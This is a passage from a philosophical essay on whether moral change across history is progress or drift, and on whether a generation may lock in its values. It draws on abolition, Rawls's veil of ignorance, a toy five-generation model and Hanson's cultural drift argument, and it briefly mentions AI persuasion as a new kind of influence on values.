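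A reader of Phil Goetz's *Value evolution*, an essay arguing that values adapt without improving, proposed a similar test with time travellers. A modern visitor to Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, while a Roman visitor to the present would be surprised, but not horrified, that we can feed people without slaves. Others answered that the Roman might be appalled by much else, such as women with authority over men. One compared him to people today who think criminals deserve to suffer and would oppose a gentler system even if it reduced crime. The example also invites the position-swap test, in which we consider how we would judge these changes if we had lived before them.

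### Who has dropped out of the circle

Many accounts of moral progress describe an expanding circle, in which people came to care about their tribe, then their nation, then all of humanity and finally animals. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern replies that these accounts leave out those who have dropped out of the circle. Ancient Greek states honoured the wishes, property and sacred places of gods, and families fed their dead and kept up their tombs, but most people in the modern West do none of this.

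The gods are the weakest example of shrinking moral concern, because a man who stops sacrificing to Pan when he no longer believes in Pan hasn't become more callous. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, argued similarly that a magistrate who stopped hanging witches because he no longer believed in them had become no kinder, just as a man isn't kind for setting no mousetraps when he thinks his house has no mice. So if witch trials ended because people understood the world better, their end isn't evidence of growing compassion either. Gwern suspects the same is true of the rarity of executions for treason in the United States, which may show only that traitors can no longer do the country much harm.

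Concern for the dead does seem to have shrunk, and this example is harder to dismiss because nobody doubts that they existed. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers for him a year. The fellows may be right that prayer does him no good, but they hold property that he gave them for a purpose they no longer serve. English law also restricts attempts to control property indefinitely after death. As the case of the scholar's manuscript showed, whether the wishes of the dead deserve respect is partly a question of value.

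Other practices have come and gone. Rome's early laws required fathers to kill deformed newborns, and later emperors banned infanticide with little effect. Some northern European peoples used little judicial torture until Rome ruled them. They gave it up after Rome fell, resumed it when states revived Roman law, and later abandoned it again. Gwern doubts that modern prisons are much better than flogging. The US Justice Department first counted 935 confirmed cases of sexual abuse in detention for 2008, then estimated 216,000 victims.

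Gwern asks whether the circle of moral concern has expanded or only shifted. His examples refute the claim that concern has only grown. They are weaker evidence against Armstrong's narrower claim, since torture, infanticide and prison rape all have living victims, and most people who defend these practices defend them as necessary rather than good. The persistence of these practices suggests that such progress is easy to lose.

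### The abolition of slavery

Goetz goes further than Gwern and denies that any evidence could show that morality has improved. He argues that a society that came to believe other values were better than its own would already have adopted them, so every society must think its own values best. His readers pointed out that the ancient Greeks and Hindus believed that people had declined from a better age. One defender answered that these societies thought they had fallen short of their standards, not that the standards had become worse. But a person can also want to be more generous than she is, and a society can have similar preferences about its own values, or meta-preferences. Goetz is right that no observation can prove a moral standard correct, but someone who has adopted a standard, such as that fewer people should live in fear of a whip, can find plenty of evidence about whether things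 have improved by that standard.

Goetz argues that people adopt a moral advance when it becomes economically useful to those in power. He says the northern United States had little use for slaves because its growing season was short, and that machines would soon have made slavery unprofitable in the South as well. His readers pointed out that factories could have used slaves all year round, and that mechanical cotton pickers did not come into wide use until the middle of the twentieth century. They also noted that most of the tropical colonies in the Americas had abolished slavery well before the United States did in 1865.

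Historians have debated a more careful version of the same idea. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) explains that research in the 1970s disproved the first claim by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained profitable well into the nineteenth century. The second claim lasted longer and led historians to look for links between the antislavery movement and wider social changes.

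The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, gives more weight to political circumstance. Many people in Britain and America already thought slavery wrong but treated it as part of how the world worked. During the American Revolution, each side blamed the other for slavery, which turned a shared embarrassment into a political issue. The campaign against the slave trade began in London in the late 1780s, when the trade was at its height. Quakers, evangelicals and ambitious young men such as Thomas Clarkson each found that the campaign also served their other aims. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and Britain then pressed other countries to follow.

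Brown's account makes abolition hard to use as evidence about values, because if most people had long disapproved of slavery, much of what changed was their willingness to act. The same distinction between values and willingness to act complicated Savoie's figures on lapsed altruists. Some values did change. People came to admire strong feeling, and they began to ridicule the old doctrine that captives in a just war could be enslaved because their captors had spared their lives. But racial hierarchy, the value that Wei Dai emphasised, largely survived, and nearly all the European abolitionists believed in some form of racial inferiority.

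The philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral change is highly contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise. Much of the research he relied on was Brown's, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for a podcast. Brown is more cautious. He denies that abolition was inevitable and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but he declines to call its end unlikely or "highly contingent". Wyman-McCarthy reports that Brown does call the origins of the British movement "deeply contingent" in his book. The two claims are compatible because a movement can begin by accident in one country even if something like it was likely to begin somewhere.

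The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives a further argument in its notes to the podcast. Slavery existed in Greece, Rome, China and the Islamic world, yet a lasting campaign to end it arose only once, which would be surprising if abolition were inevitable. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because abolition might have needed conditions that no earlier society had, such as cheap printing and a powerful parliament. Also, once Britain had begun to force abolition on other societies, nobody could observe whether they would have ended slavery on their own.

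Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is evidence against this. Enslaved people there revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies within a few years, more than a decade before Britain ended even the slave trade. But Napoleon restored slavery, and France didn't abolish it for good until 1848. That reversal suggests abolition was not especially hard to undo in its early years, before a great power enforced it.

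The dispute over whether abolition was lucky or inevitable affects how confident anyone should be that similar improvements will follow. It doesn't settle whether abolition was progress, because a change can be good or bad either way.

### Wealth, education and values

Survey research gives some reason to think moral change is more predictable than it looks from the history of a single movement. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up with enough food and physical safety care more as adults about personal freedom, self-expression and the environment. They tend to keep these priorities, so a country's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. The World Values Survey, which he helped to found, has collected answers to similar questions in many countries since the early 1980s. Inglehart, Christian Welzel and others have found that values emphasising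 individual freedom and equality tend to spread as countries become richer and better educated, even when the countries start from very different traditions.

One critic of MacAskill thinks he overstates the role of chance. MacAskill imagines history rerun a hundred times up to today's level of technology, and thinks it more likely than not that between 10 and 90 of the resulting worlds would keep more than 1 per cent of their people in slavery. The critic expects far fewer such worlds, because the education and wealth that come with modern technology seem to favour values hostile to slavery.

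The same research also finds large, lasting differences between cultures. Welzel reported in 2021 that the broad cultural zone a country belongs to accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in countries' levels of democracy, and that this pattern had stayed remarkably constant for 120 years, even as the worldwide balance of democracies and autocracies changed. These figures concern governments more than private morals, but they matter for Schwitzgebel's test because a magnetic value should pull distant cultures towards it and narrow the gap between them and the rest. Cultures that move in the same direction but stay equally far apart may only be responding to the same pressure.

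Several decades of surveys also can't show what would have happened without Western power, which spread markets, schools and ideas together. And a broad trend may be a poor guide to people's views on a particular question. Even if wealth makes people more concerned about the environment, it may not make them care about people who will live in a thousand years. Finally, it is easier to explain the values of the 1960s by the prosperity of the 1950s than it would have been to predict them.

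Some large changes came before any such prosperity. In the villages of eighteenth-century Eastern Japan, many people thought that parents could, and sometimes should, kill a newborn. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates that perhaps a third of lives there ended in infanticide. Officials and wealthy villagers campaigned against it, paid poor families to raise children and made women report their pregnancies. By 1850, before Japan industrialised, a typical couple in the region was raising four or five children. One reviewer attributes the missing births to abortion instead, and parents under surveillance may have changed their conduct before they changed their minds. But modern wealth and schooling can't explain either possibility.

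### What to expect of later change

If past moral change was a random walk, the present generation should expect its descendants to move away from its values, which will usually be a loss by its own standard. The apparent improvement of the past is no reason to expect otherwise, because a random walk would also have produced it.

If people have changed their values mainly by learning and reasoning, there is more cause for hope, because their descendants will probably know more than they do. But the tendency to improve may be too weak to rely on. Suppose each generation has a 55 per cent chance of moving one step towards better values and a 45 per cent chance of moving one step away. Over a hundred generations, the average gain is 10 steps, with a standard deviation of about 10. After twenty-five generations, there is still about a 31 per cent chance that values are worse than at the start.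 Someone could therefore reasonably expect values to improve over thousands of years and still worry that they will be worse in her grandchildren's time.

If values follow wealth, power or economic need, their future depends on whether those conditions last. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that technology had so far pushed moral opinion in roughly one direction but could later push it in another, and that slavery might return if someone invented perfect mind control. A person who likes how prosperity has changed moral opinion therefore has a reason to protect prosperity, and less reason to assume that people would keep those opinions without it.

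Armstrong's mixed account seems to fit the evidence best, if we treat the gains as reversible. It gives the present generation some reason to hope that people will keep finding ways to help those who are now treated badly, because the victims want the change, and greater knowledge and resources make it easier. It gives no similar reason to expect better judgement about honour, family or what we owe the dead, so the altruist's great-grandchildren may be kinder to prisoners than she is and still see nothing wrong with ignoring her will.

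## Judging past change from our ancestors' position

When the altruist's great-grandchildren ignore her will, they treat her as she has treated people who died long before she was born. She doesn't pray for those people's souls or share their horror of moneylending, and she is glad not to. The AI researcher Paul Christiano once suggested that normal variation in future values might be acceptable for "decision-theoretic reasons", since we have benefited from past shifts.

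Christiano gave the idea a single line in an exchange with Wei Dai about whether AI might corrupt human values. He was laying out one version of the case for worrying. He listed the idea with two other possibilities and added that new kinds of variation might not be acceptable. He neither endorsed nor explained it, so anyone who relies on it has to supply the reasoning.

### Trading places

The position-swap test is one way to judge past change from our ancestors' position. Suppose a woman wants to preserve her society's present values permanently. She begins by imagining that she lives in England in 1400 and has the values of a devout person of that time. She has to imagine having those values because, with her modern opinions, she would welcome most of the later changes.

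In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts this kind of exercise with the advice of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend their concern for those nearby to people further away. Following Mengzi, the woman might start from her patience with her daughter's odd opinions and work outwards to strangers not yet born. Unlike the position-swap test, this would not require her to ask what someone in 1400 would think of her.

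Suppose someone who wants to preserve her present values imagines looking ahead to our time from 1400. She would see respectable people living off interest, unmarried parents who feel no shame, and an Oxford college that has let its founder's prayers dwindle to two a year. These changes would look like drift to her, and she would have as much reason to prevent them as she now has to prevent drift in her grandchildren's values.

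Then she returns to her own time, glad that the people of 1400 failed to make their values permanent, because she would otherwise be living under rules that she finds cruel or pointless. So she has to ask what entitles her to make her own values permanent for her descendants. If the only difference between her and the people of 1400 is her place in time, that seems too little to justify it. Tremmel (2013), in *Convention of All Generations*, quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a difference in people's position in time "does not in itself justify treating them differently".

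She knows more than people did in 1400, but her descendants will probably know more than she does, so her greater knowledge is a poor reason for values to stop changing with her. She might also say that future changes will differ in kind from past ones, which would be a relevant difference if true.

Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Kant Challenges His Society to Embrace Reason*, an extract from his 1784 essay on enlightenment. He denied that a church council could bind itself by oath to an unalterable doctrine. Such a contract was "null and void" even if parliaments and solemn treaties confirmed it, and later ages were entitled to reject it. His reason was that the proper destiny of human nature lies in progress, so his argument is weaker if later ages add errors as fast as they remove them. The woman taking the test only has to see that people in each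 age would rather live by their own values than by those of people long dead, which doesn't require her to believe in progress.

### A policy for every generation

The woman can turn the same thought into a choice of policy by asking which rule about fixing values she would choose for all generations if she didn't know which generation was hers. Rawls made this kind of reasoning famous with his "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the imagined parties to his social contract choose principles of justice without knowing their own characteristics or their social and historical circumstances.

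Rawls had difficulty applying the device to how much each generation should save for the next. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains in *The good news about just saving* that the parties want as much as possible for themselves and know that they all belong to the same generation. On those assumptions, it is hard to see why they would save anything. They don't know which generation they belong to, but this gives them no reason to save, because their predecessors have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide now can change that.

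An obvious remedy is to make members of all generations parties to the contract. According to *Justice and Future Generations*, Rawls dismissed this as stretching fantasy too far. He wanted people to be able to enter the original position at any time, just by arguing within its restrictions. The philosopher Marcos Picchio explains that Rawls later proposed instead that the correct savings principle is the one any generation would have wanted preceding generations to follow.

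If we replace saving with leaving values open, this is very nearly the position-swap test. It also brings a well-known objection, that the first generation has no predecessors to want anything from and so bears the rule's burden without benefiting. Picchio argues that the objection loses its force once we describe the parties' reasoning properly. The first generation to hold values is long dead, but a similar problem could arise for the first generation with effective means of fixing its values. Its members could say that their ancestors never held back for their sake, because those ancestors never had the choice.

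### Why this is neither gratitude nor a bargain

One participant in an online discussion of what the living owe the past concluded that he owed his ancestors gratitude for having more choices than they did, and that he owed his descendants the same freedom, including the freedom to make choices he would consider wrong. Gratitude doesn't lead to this attitude, attractive as it is. We are normally grateful for what people meant to give us, and the people of 1400 didn't mean to give us relaxed views about marriage. If we wanted to thank them, we should presumably do something they would have liked, such as restoring the nine chaplains New College no longer has.

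The test also isn't a bargain in which each generation leaves its successors free in return for having been left free, because the dead can't benefit from it. Christiano's phrase "decision-theoretic reasons" does suggest some kind of exchange, though, and his interview with Rob Wiblin, transcribed in part as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, gives a better idea of how he thinks about such cases. He takes two practical lessons from decision theory. One is to consider what would have happened if other people had believed you would decide as you do. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told her if they had expected her to reveal it. The other is to be fairly nice to people whose values you don't share, because you could have been in their position and they in yours.

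The first lesson fits a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she is sure he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing. But she would have left him in the desert if he were going to reason that way, so he is better off being someone who pays. Under an "updateless" decision theory, he should follow the policy that would have looked best before he learned where he was. Christiano thinks much of the disagreement with philosophers here is about how to use words like "right", since most who call paying a mistake would still want to be the kind of person who pays.

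The driver helps the hitchhiker because she predicts that he will pay. The people of 1400, by contrast, left their values open mostly because they had no way to make them permanent, not because they predicted that we would leave ours open. Where they had a partial way, such as an endowment for perpetual prayers, they used it. So their restraint didn't depend on ours, even in the loose sense in which the hitchhiker's rescue depends on his paying.

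Christiano's second lesson is closer to ordinary morality than to decision theory. It resembles the Golden Rule, which he has said he finds very compelling. Wei Dai asked him whether someone who already cares about others' values for their own sake, and then adds a decision-theoretic reason to respect them, might count one intuition twice. Christiano partly agreed. He thought that if decision theory explains the intuition, the intuition is weaker evidence of what we value, although he might accept some double counting. The woman who wants to fix her society's values faces the same risk. If she already respects her descendants' wishes because she loves them, the position-swap test may not give her a wholly separate reason to respect them.

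Generations that overlap do make real exchanges with each other. People endow foundations partly because they expect their successors to respect the purpose, and they would endow fewer if the state confiscated everything at death. One participant in the discussion of what we owe the past suggested that people might also have more children if they expected them to carry on their values. Another pointed out that this involves only ordinary cause and effect, because children see how their parents treat their grandparents.

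This exchange is a reason to give the wishes of the dead some weight. The woman wants her predecessors to leave her free and her successors to take her wishes seriously. If she didn't know her place in the line, she would probably choose a rule that let people change the purposes of what they inherit, but only for a good reason. Under such a rule, one chaplain and two prayers a year might be a fair compromise with the wishes of New College's founder.

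### Five generations

A small model can illustrate what someone would choose behind the veil. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate anything. Five generations each rule for one period, and each cares about all five periods. A generation values a period at 1 if its own values govern it, and at 0.8 if the values of the generation just before or just after it do. Each further step multiplies the figure by 0.8 again. If r(t) is the generation whose values govern period t, the score of generation i is

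Σ 0.8^|i − r(t)|, added up over the five periods.

Under continued drift, each generation's values govern its own period, and the third generation scores 0.64 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 3.88. If the first generation locks in its values, they govern all five periods, so the third generation scores 5 × 0.64 = 3.20. In the last row of the table, the first two generations' values govern their own periods, and the third generation locks in its values from its own period on.

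| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation locks in | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 3.36 |
| Drift continues | 3.36 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 3.36 | 3.62 |
| Third generation locks in | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.44 | 3.55 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

Someone who had an equal chance of belonging to any of the five generations, and wanted the highest expected score, would reject a lock-in by the first. The rule "fix your values if you can" would lead to that lock-in, because the first generation would follow it and leave the others nothing to decide. She would also reject endless drift, and would want change to stop with the third generation, whose values are closest overall to everyone else's.

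The average does not show that the fourth and fifth generations do worse when the third locks in its values than they would under drift. Someone who cared most about the worst-off generation would prefer drift, under which no generation scores less than 3.36. The result also depends on people caring about periods other than their own. If each generation cared only about its own period, the average score would be a perfect 1 under drift, 0.89 under a lock-in by the third generation, and 0.67 under a lock-in by the first.

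A more serious difficulty is that the third generation has to know that it is the third. If the generation that locks in its values is chosen at random from the five, the average is 3.62, exactly the same as under drift, because the losses from locking in early cancel the gains from locking in midway. So a generation that doesn't know its position can't expect to improve the average by locking in, and it risks being the first.

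With a hundred generations, the average is about 5.00 if the first locks in, 8.60 if drift continues, and 8.80 if the fiftieth locks in. Locking in at the fiftieth therefore gains very little over drift, and it leaves the last generations much worse off. The hundredth scores about 5 under drift and practically nothing if the fiftieth has fixed its values. An open-ended series has no middle generation, because each generation has a finite number of predecessors and no known limit to the number of successors. The model gives good grounds for condemning an early lock-in. It doesn't show that change should never stop, but real people can't use it to tell whether they are the generation that should stop it.

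### Choosing without a veil

Nobody stands behind the veil of ignorance. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), Scott Alexander points out that a king asked to renounce oppression knows that he is the king. Alexander imagines a hundred men ranked by strength, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. The stronger can always rob the weaker, but a god enforces any agreement they sign. At first sight, Mr. 1 to Mr. 50 should sign a ban on robbery, because they are robbed at least roughly as often as they rob.

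But Mr. 50 can see that nobody stronger will sign. He would give up his chance to rob the weaker men and get no protection in return, so he refuses. Mr. 49 then faces the same choice and refuses too, and so does each man down to Mr. 2. Alexander calls this a stupid result. He thinks such people ought to have some basis for cooperating, but he isn't sure what it would be.

Generations are in a similar position. The earliest is the strongest because it can bind all the later ones, but they cannot bind it. If it leaves its values open to change, the second generation already benefits and gains nothing for itself by doing the same for the third.

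In some repeated dealings, people can sustain cooperation if they don't know when the dealings will end. In *Future Generations*, an episode of Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson's podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson describes the standard analysis of repeated games. If the players know which round is the last, they won't cooperate in it, because they have no future retaliation to fear. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning fails if the last round comes at random, because the players can't tell which round to reason back from.

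Not knowing when the last human generation will live doesn't protect anyone from a lock-in. Uncertainty about which round is last helps players cooperate when they will meet again and can punish each other, but people born in three hundred years can't punish us. The most they could do is ignore our wishes, and a successful lock-in would prevent even that. So the position-swap test gives a reason only to people who already think they should treat other generations fairly. A generation that wants its own way and has the power to get it can decline the test without misjudging its own interests.

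### Whose values count the benefit

The woman is glad that values have changed since 1400, but she judges those changes by the values they gave her. As the random walk showed, her gladness is not evidence that the changes were improvements.

This is correct, but it barely weakens the test, because each row of the table already gives every generation's score by its own values. When the first generation forgoes a lock-in, its score falls from 5.00 to 3.36, which is a real loss in the model. The test depends on the fact that people in every generation would make the same complaint if their predecessors had bound them.

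The same thought leads to a worse problem. In the model, later generations keep their own values and resent being bound by those of the first. But if the first generation shaped its descendants' minds so thoroughly that they fully shared its values, all five generations would score 5.00, and early lock-in would be the best policy. If the people of 1400 had managed this, the woman would be a devout believer, glad of what they had done.

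Few people will accept this result, for much the same reason that Gandhi shouldn't accept a pill that would make him a contented murderer. Judging the lock-in by the values later people would have had if left alone would avoid it, but would give weight to people who never exist, the same problem that weakened the case for a compromise among possible future selves. It seems better to limit the test to arrangements that would leave people living under rules they reject. That still covers the oaths, endowments and unalterable laws by which past generations tried to bind later ones, since those generations couldn't control what their descendants would think.

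### Ancestors who would refuse

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Robin Hanson (2023) writes that most people have always feared change, and that they would probably have voted against most past changes if they had really understood what was coming. He thinks that if long-term change has been good on the whole, this is partly because few people knew what the future held. He worries that people who can now see further ahead will stop one change after another until progress ends.

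Hanson's claim about how people would have voted is a guess, but a plausible one, and it fits the model. The first generation would certainly vote for a lock-in, since it scores 5.00 that way. But someone taking the test has to consider what people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. Our ancestors were in the same position as we are here, because they had ancestors too. A bishop in 1400 would have been horrified by the present, but equally horrified if the priests of pagan Rome had fixed their religion for all time. If he was glad that they failed, he had a reason to doubt that he was entitled to fix his own.

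The bishop believes that the Romans were wrong about the gods and that he is right, so he would choose the rule "fix your values if they are true". But the Roman priests would have applied this rule with equal confidence. If everyone followed it, it would work much like "fix your values if you are sure of them", and people who were sure have often been wrong.

The bishop might still insist that God's revelation puts him in a different position from the Romans, and the position-swap test cannot refute that belief. A modern secular person who considers human rights simply true can argue the same way. She has to decide whether she has better grounds for her confidence than the bishop had for his, or only the same feeling of certainty.

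### People the test leaves out

The woman asks herself whether she is glad about past changes, but she is one of those who came out well from them, and others didn't. Someone who asks only the heirs of a change will approve of a conquest if it was thorough enough. In the late eighth century, Charlemagne made it a capital crime for a Saxon to refuse baptism. A Christian in modern Saxony may be glad that the old religion died out, but nobody can ask the Saxons who were killed for keeping it, and they left no community to speak for their values.

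The test can work better when it is used to choose a general policy. Someone who doesn't know her place in history could turn out to be the modern Christian or the Saxon threatened with death for refusing to convert. She has good reason to choose a rule that lets values change through argument, example and generational turnover, and forbids people to impose their values by killing those who disagree. Under that rule, our ancestors should have been open to persuasion, but the Saxons had every right to fight for their values.

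Benefiting from a past wrong doesn't commit anyone to permitting similar wrongs. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees would not exist without the war that displaced them, but she doesn't have to support war. Similarly, people can be glad to hold their present values without approving of everything that led to them.

The five-generation model can't represent any of this, because it treats each generation as a single person with one set of values. Masters and slaves belonged to the same generation, and a policy that suited that generation "on average" might have suited only the masters. To take the test fairly, the woman has to imagine being each of them.

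### Contented successors

Finally, the test may justify too many changes. Suppose that over the next century people gradually come to enjoy serving a hereditary caste and lose all interest in governing themselves. They are grateful that we did not lock in our love of freedom. If the test is whether successors are glad of a change, this change passes it.

Behind the veil, the earlier generations count too, so their successors' gladness isn't all that matters. Suppose that in the five-generation model a break between the third and fourth generations leaves people on each side caring nothing for the values on the other. The average under drift falls from 3.62 to 2.22, but the last two generations would never notice the loss because they are content with their own rule.

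The reply is weaker in a longer series. If the same break comes after the third of a hundred generations, the average falls only from 8.60 to 8.40, because ninety-seven generations live after it and share something with their neighbours. When enough people come later, almost any early catastrophe of values barely lowers the average. Someone who finds this unacceptable can give up averaging and ask for a policy that no generation could reasonably complain about. The first three generations would then have a strong complaint against the break. The second and third have a much weaker complaint against ordinary drift, because each has also gained by living after its predecessors rather than under their rule. The first has no such gain, but sparing it the loss would mean binding everyone who came later.

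That answer works only for kinds of change that earlier generations have gone through. The woman can weigh what the devout of 1400 lost against what she gained, because she knows a good deal about both. She can't make the same comparison for a new kind of change, because nobody has yet inherited its results.

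## Why new kinds of change call for more caution

Not knowing how a change will turn out is a weak reason to resist it, since it might turn out well. Paul Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai contains the beginnings of a stronger reason. Christiano starts from the possibility that human values are very sensitive to people's surroundings, and he lists three ways this could matter. Historical variation in values may itself be bad, because we care mostly about our particular values. Values may be "hardened" against the kinds of shift that occur in nature but less robust against new kinds. Or ordinary variation may be acceptable, because we have benefited from it, while new variation may not be.

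### What Christiano's possibilities imply

If the changes in values seen through history are themselves bad, it hardly matters whether a cause of change is new. A woman who cares mostly about her own values should worry about her grandchildren's friends and teachers for the same reason she would worry about a drug that altered their motives. She would rank these threats only by how much change each would bring and how easily she could prevent it. This is the argument for preserving present values without regard to fairness between generations.

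The suggestion that values are hardened is a factual claim. Stuart Armstrong mentions hatchling turtles, which crawl towards light. This used to take them to the sea, which was brighter than the land, but artificial lighting now leads them astray. Human values could fail similarly. The belief that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life has survived famine, conquest and migration, but this doesn't show that it would survive a drug that dulled gratitude. Someone who accepts this possibility should try to find out what has kept the shared values steady and want people to try unfamiliar influences on a small scale first. She can be more relaxed about argument and generational turnover, which those values have already survived.

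Political upheavals may work the same way. One participant in an online discussion expected any new Cultural Revolution to fade and longer-term moral trends to resume. Another replied that new technology could end this tendency, because the revolutionaries might build their values into a powerful AI before their fervour passed.

The remaining possibility is that fairness requires the woman to tolerate the kinds of change she has benefited from, as the position-swap test suggests. Nobody has yet benefited from an ancestor's tolerance of brain implants, so fairness doesn't require her to tolerate them. But her reason to resist them has to come from the argument for preserving values, on which drift is a loss by present standards. Fairness obliges her to accept that loss when it comes from kinds of change she has benefited from, but otherwise the loss is a reason to resist. So if someone sees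 no loss in ordinary drift, this possibility gives them no reason to fear the new kind.

Christiano speculated that change within one generation could halve the value of the future, unless values were hardened against it or the change was acceptable for decision-theoretic reasons. He gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that AI would speed up the causes of drift radically more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent it. He noted that this whole argument depends on several uncertain steps. He also thought the main obstacle in most practical situations was that most people don't care about preventing drift, rather than that they don't know how.

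### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks societies have already lost what used to keep changes in their values in check. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a driver, who stays on the road only if the car's speed, the bends and his reaction time stay within certain limits. He argues that cultures likewise stay viable only if there is enough variety among them and enough selection between them, given how fast their surroundings and customs change.

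By Hanson's account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease struck often, and when a community's customs went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that these communities went wrong a lot. Competition among them, rather than good judgement within them, protected humanity. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and the world's elites now share something close to a single culture. Wealth and peace keep failing cultures alive, while activists push for moral changes that mostly have nothing to do with survival. Differences in birth rates are the main form of selection left, and they take centuries to have an effect.

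Hanson exempts technology and business practice, where people can easily try things separately. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that company cultures also change quickly, usually for the worse, and that industries improve mainly because good companies replace bad ones. Whole civilisations are too few, and fail too rarely, to improve this way.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that comes neither from selection nor from a way of adapting that selection favoured long ago. A society that gave up child marriage after hearing good arguments could be drifting in his sense, even though its members endorsed the reasoning. When a famine destroyed a gentle village and a harsher one took over its fields, the change was not drift, although nobody had learned that harshness was better. The old process of selection favoured customs that helped groups survive, whether or not they were kind, so anyone who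 cares about kindness has limited reason to miss it.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online essay about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, argues that if the Amish eventually replace liberal societies, selection will be working normally. It points out that the losses Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture that is in danger. Hanson accepted this in a reply. He said that people who value things about their culture should want to prevent its replacement, as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to stop the Christians, and that looking from outside only helps them see the threat.

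With this answer, Hanson falls back on the argument for preserving present values. His Roman example shows the limits of that argument, since later Christians were glad that the Romans failed. But he can add that if a set of values leads the people who hold it to die out, no heirs will be left to be glad of it, a point that those who are content with past changes can't easily dismiss.

His forecast is less secure. He expects the world's population to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and small religious groups such as the Amish, which double every twenty years, to become dominant within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of 400,000 people would grow to about 13 billion in three hundred years, but to only about 72 million if it doubled every forty years. One reader of the essay thought that growing Amish communities might split and produce liberal offshoots, and that birth rates elsewhere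 might recover.

Another reader suggested that science now partly replaces selection, since a society that can make vaccines can learn to survive a plague without first being destroyed by one. But the reader accepted that this could fail if cultural change damaged people's ability to understand and correct their problems. That risk seems the strongest part of Hanson's case, and it doesn't depend on his predictions about the Amish. When most societies change in the same way, people have fewer examples to learn from and fewer places to go if the change turns out badly.

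### Preferences about extreme situations

Armstrong's research agenda gives a reason to distrust people's judgments when they imagine a new kind of change and ask whether they would like it. He starts from preferences between two situations that differ in only one respect, such as the wish to be rich rather than poor. These comparisons work well enough in ordinary life because familiar features occur together in familiar ways. In extreme situations, those features may no longer occur together. For example, Armstrong asks whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense we understand. He would therefore give less weight to preferences about such situations.

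Suppose a man considers an implant that would remove his jealousy. He imagines his marriage without the quarrels but otherwise unchanged. However, his jealousy may be linked to his attachment to his wife, and if he lost the jealousy he might not much mind whether she stayed. The implant may therefore not produce the situation he prefers.

But Armstrong's discount applies just as much to someone who finds the implant repulsive, so by itself it supports uncertainty rather than caution. The case for caution comes from Armstrong's further suggestion that it may be better to avoid extreme situations than to make a moral compromise that could lose part of what a person values. Armstrong would count ambiguous extreme situations as slightly bad in themselves, though other considerations could outweigh this. A slight penalty seems right for the jealous man, who can wait a few years to see how other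 people get on. It shouldn't deter someone with unbearable depression that the same technology could cure.

### Telling how new a change is

Every change is new in some respect, so "novel" is too vague to guide anyone. It helps to ask what causes the change, how long it takes compared with a generation, whether someone designed it to change minds, whether many societies are changing together, and whether people can reverse it.

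The cause of a change in values matters because people can examine an argument or an example and reject it, whereas they can't reject a chemical's effects by reasoning about them. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, but an accidental side effect can do the same.

Speed matters because small changes add up. In the five-generation model, each step leaves 80 per cent of the value by the earlier standard, so ten steps leave about 11 per cent. Ten steps take three centuries if each takes thirty years, but only a decade if each takes one year, so a child could see the whole change before she left school. One advantage of fast change is that people who remember the old values are still alive to object.

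Preachers have always tried deliberately to change minds, but they can only guess which sermons worked. Someone who can measure the effect of every message on thousands of people, and keep the messages that work, has a much stronger influence over those people.

When societies change together, they are more likely to all adopt the same disastrous value, leaving none to show the others what they have lost. If each of ten societies has a 10 per cent chance of adopting such a value, on average one will adopt it, whether or not their choices are linked. But the chance that all ten adopt it is one in 10 billion if they choose independently, and one in ten if they all move together.

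A change can be reversed only if people are able to go back and enough of them still want to. For example, a drug may wear off in a day, but that helps little if everyone who takes it wants another dose.

| | Printing | Mass schooling | Drugs or implants that alter motivation | Persuasion by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Text that readers can dispute | Lessons, habits and authority | Direct action on the brain | Conversation, with claims that may be false |
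| Speed | Decades to centuries | About a generation | Days to years | Minutes for an opinion, unknown for deep values |
| Designed to change minds | Some books | Largely | Sometimes | When someone instructs or trains it to persuade |
| Many societies together | Gradually | Gradually, under separate governments | Possible | Likely if they use the same few systems |
| Reversible | Opinions yes, the technology hardly | Partly | Varies, and the wish to reverse may go | Single conversations mostly fade |

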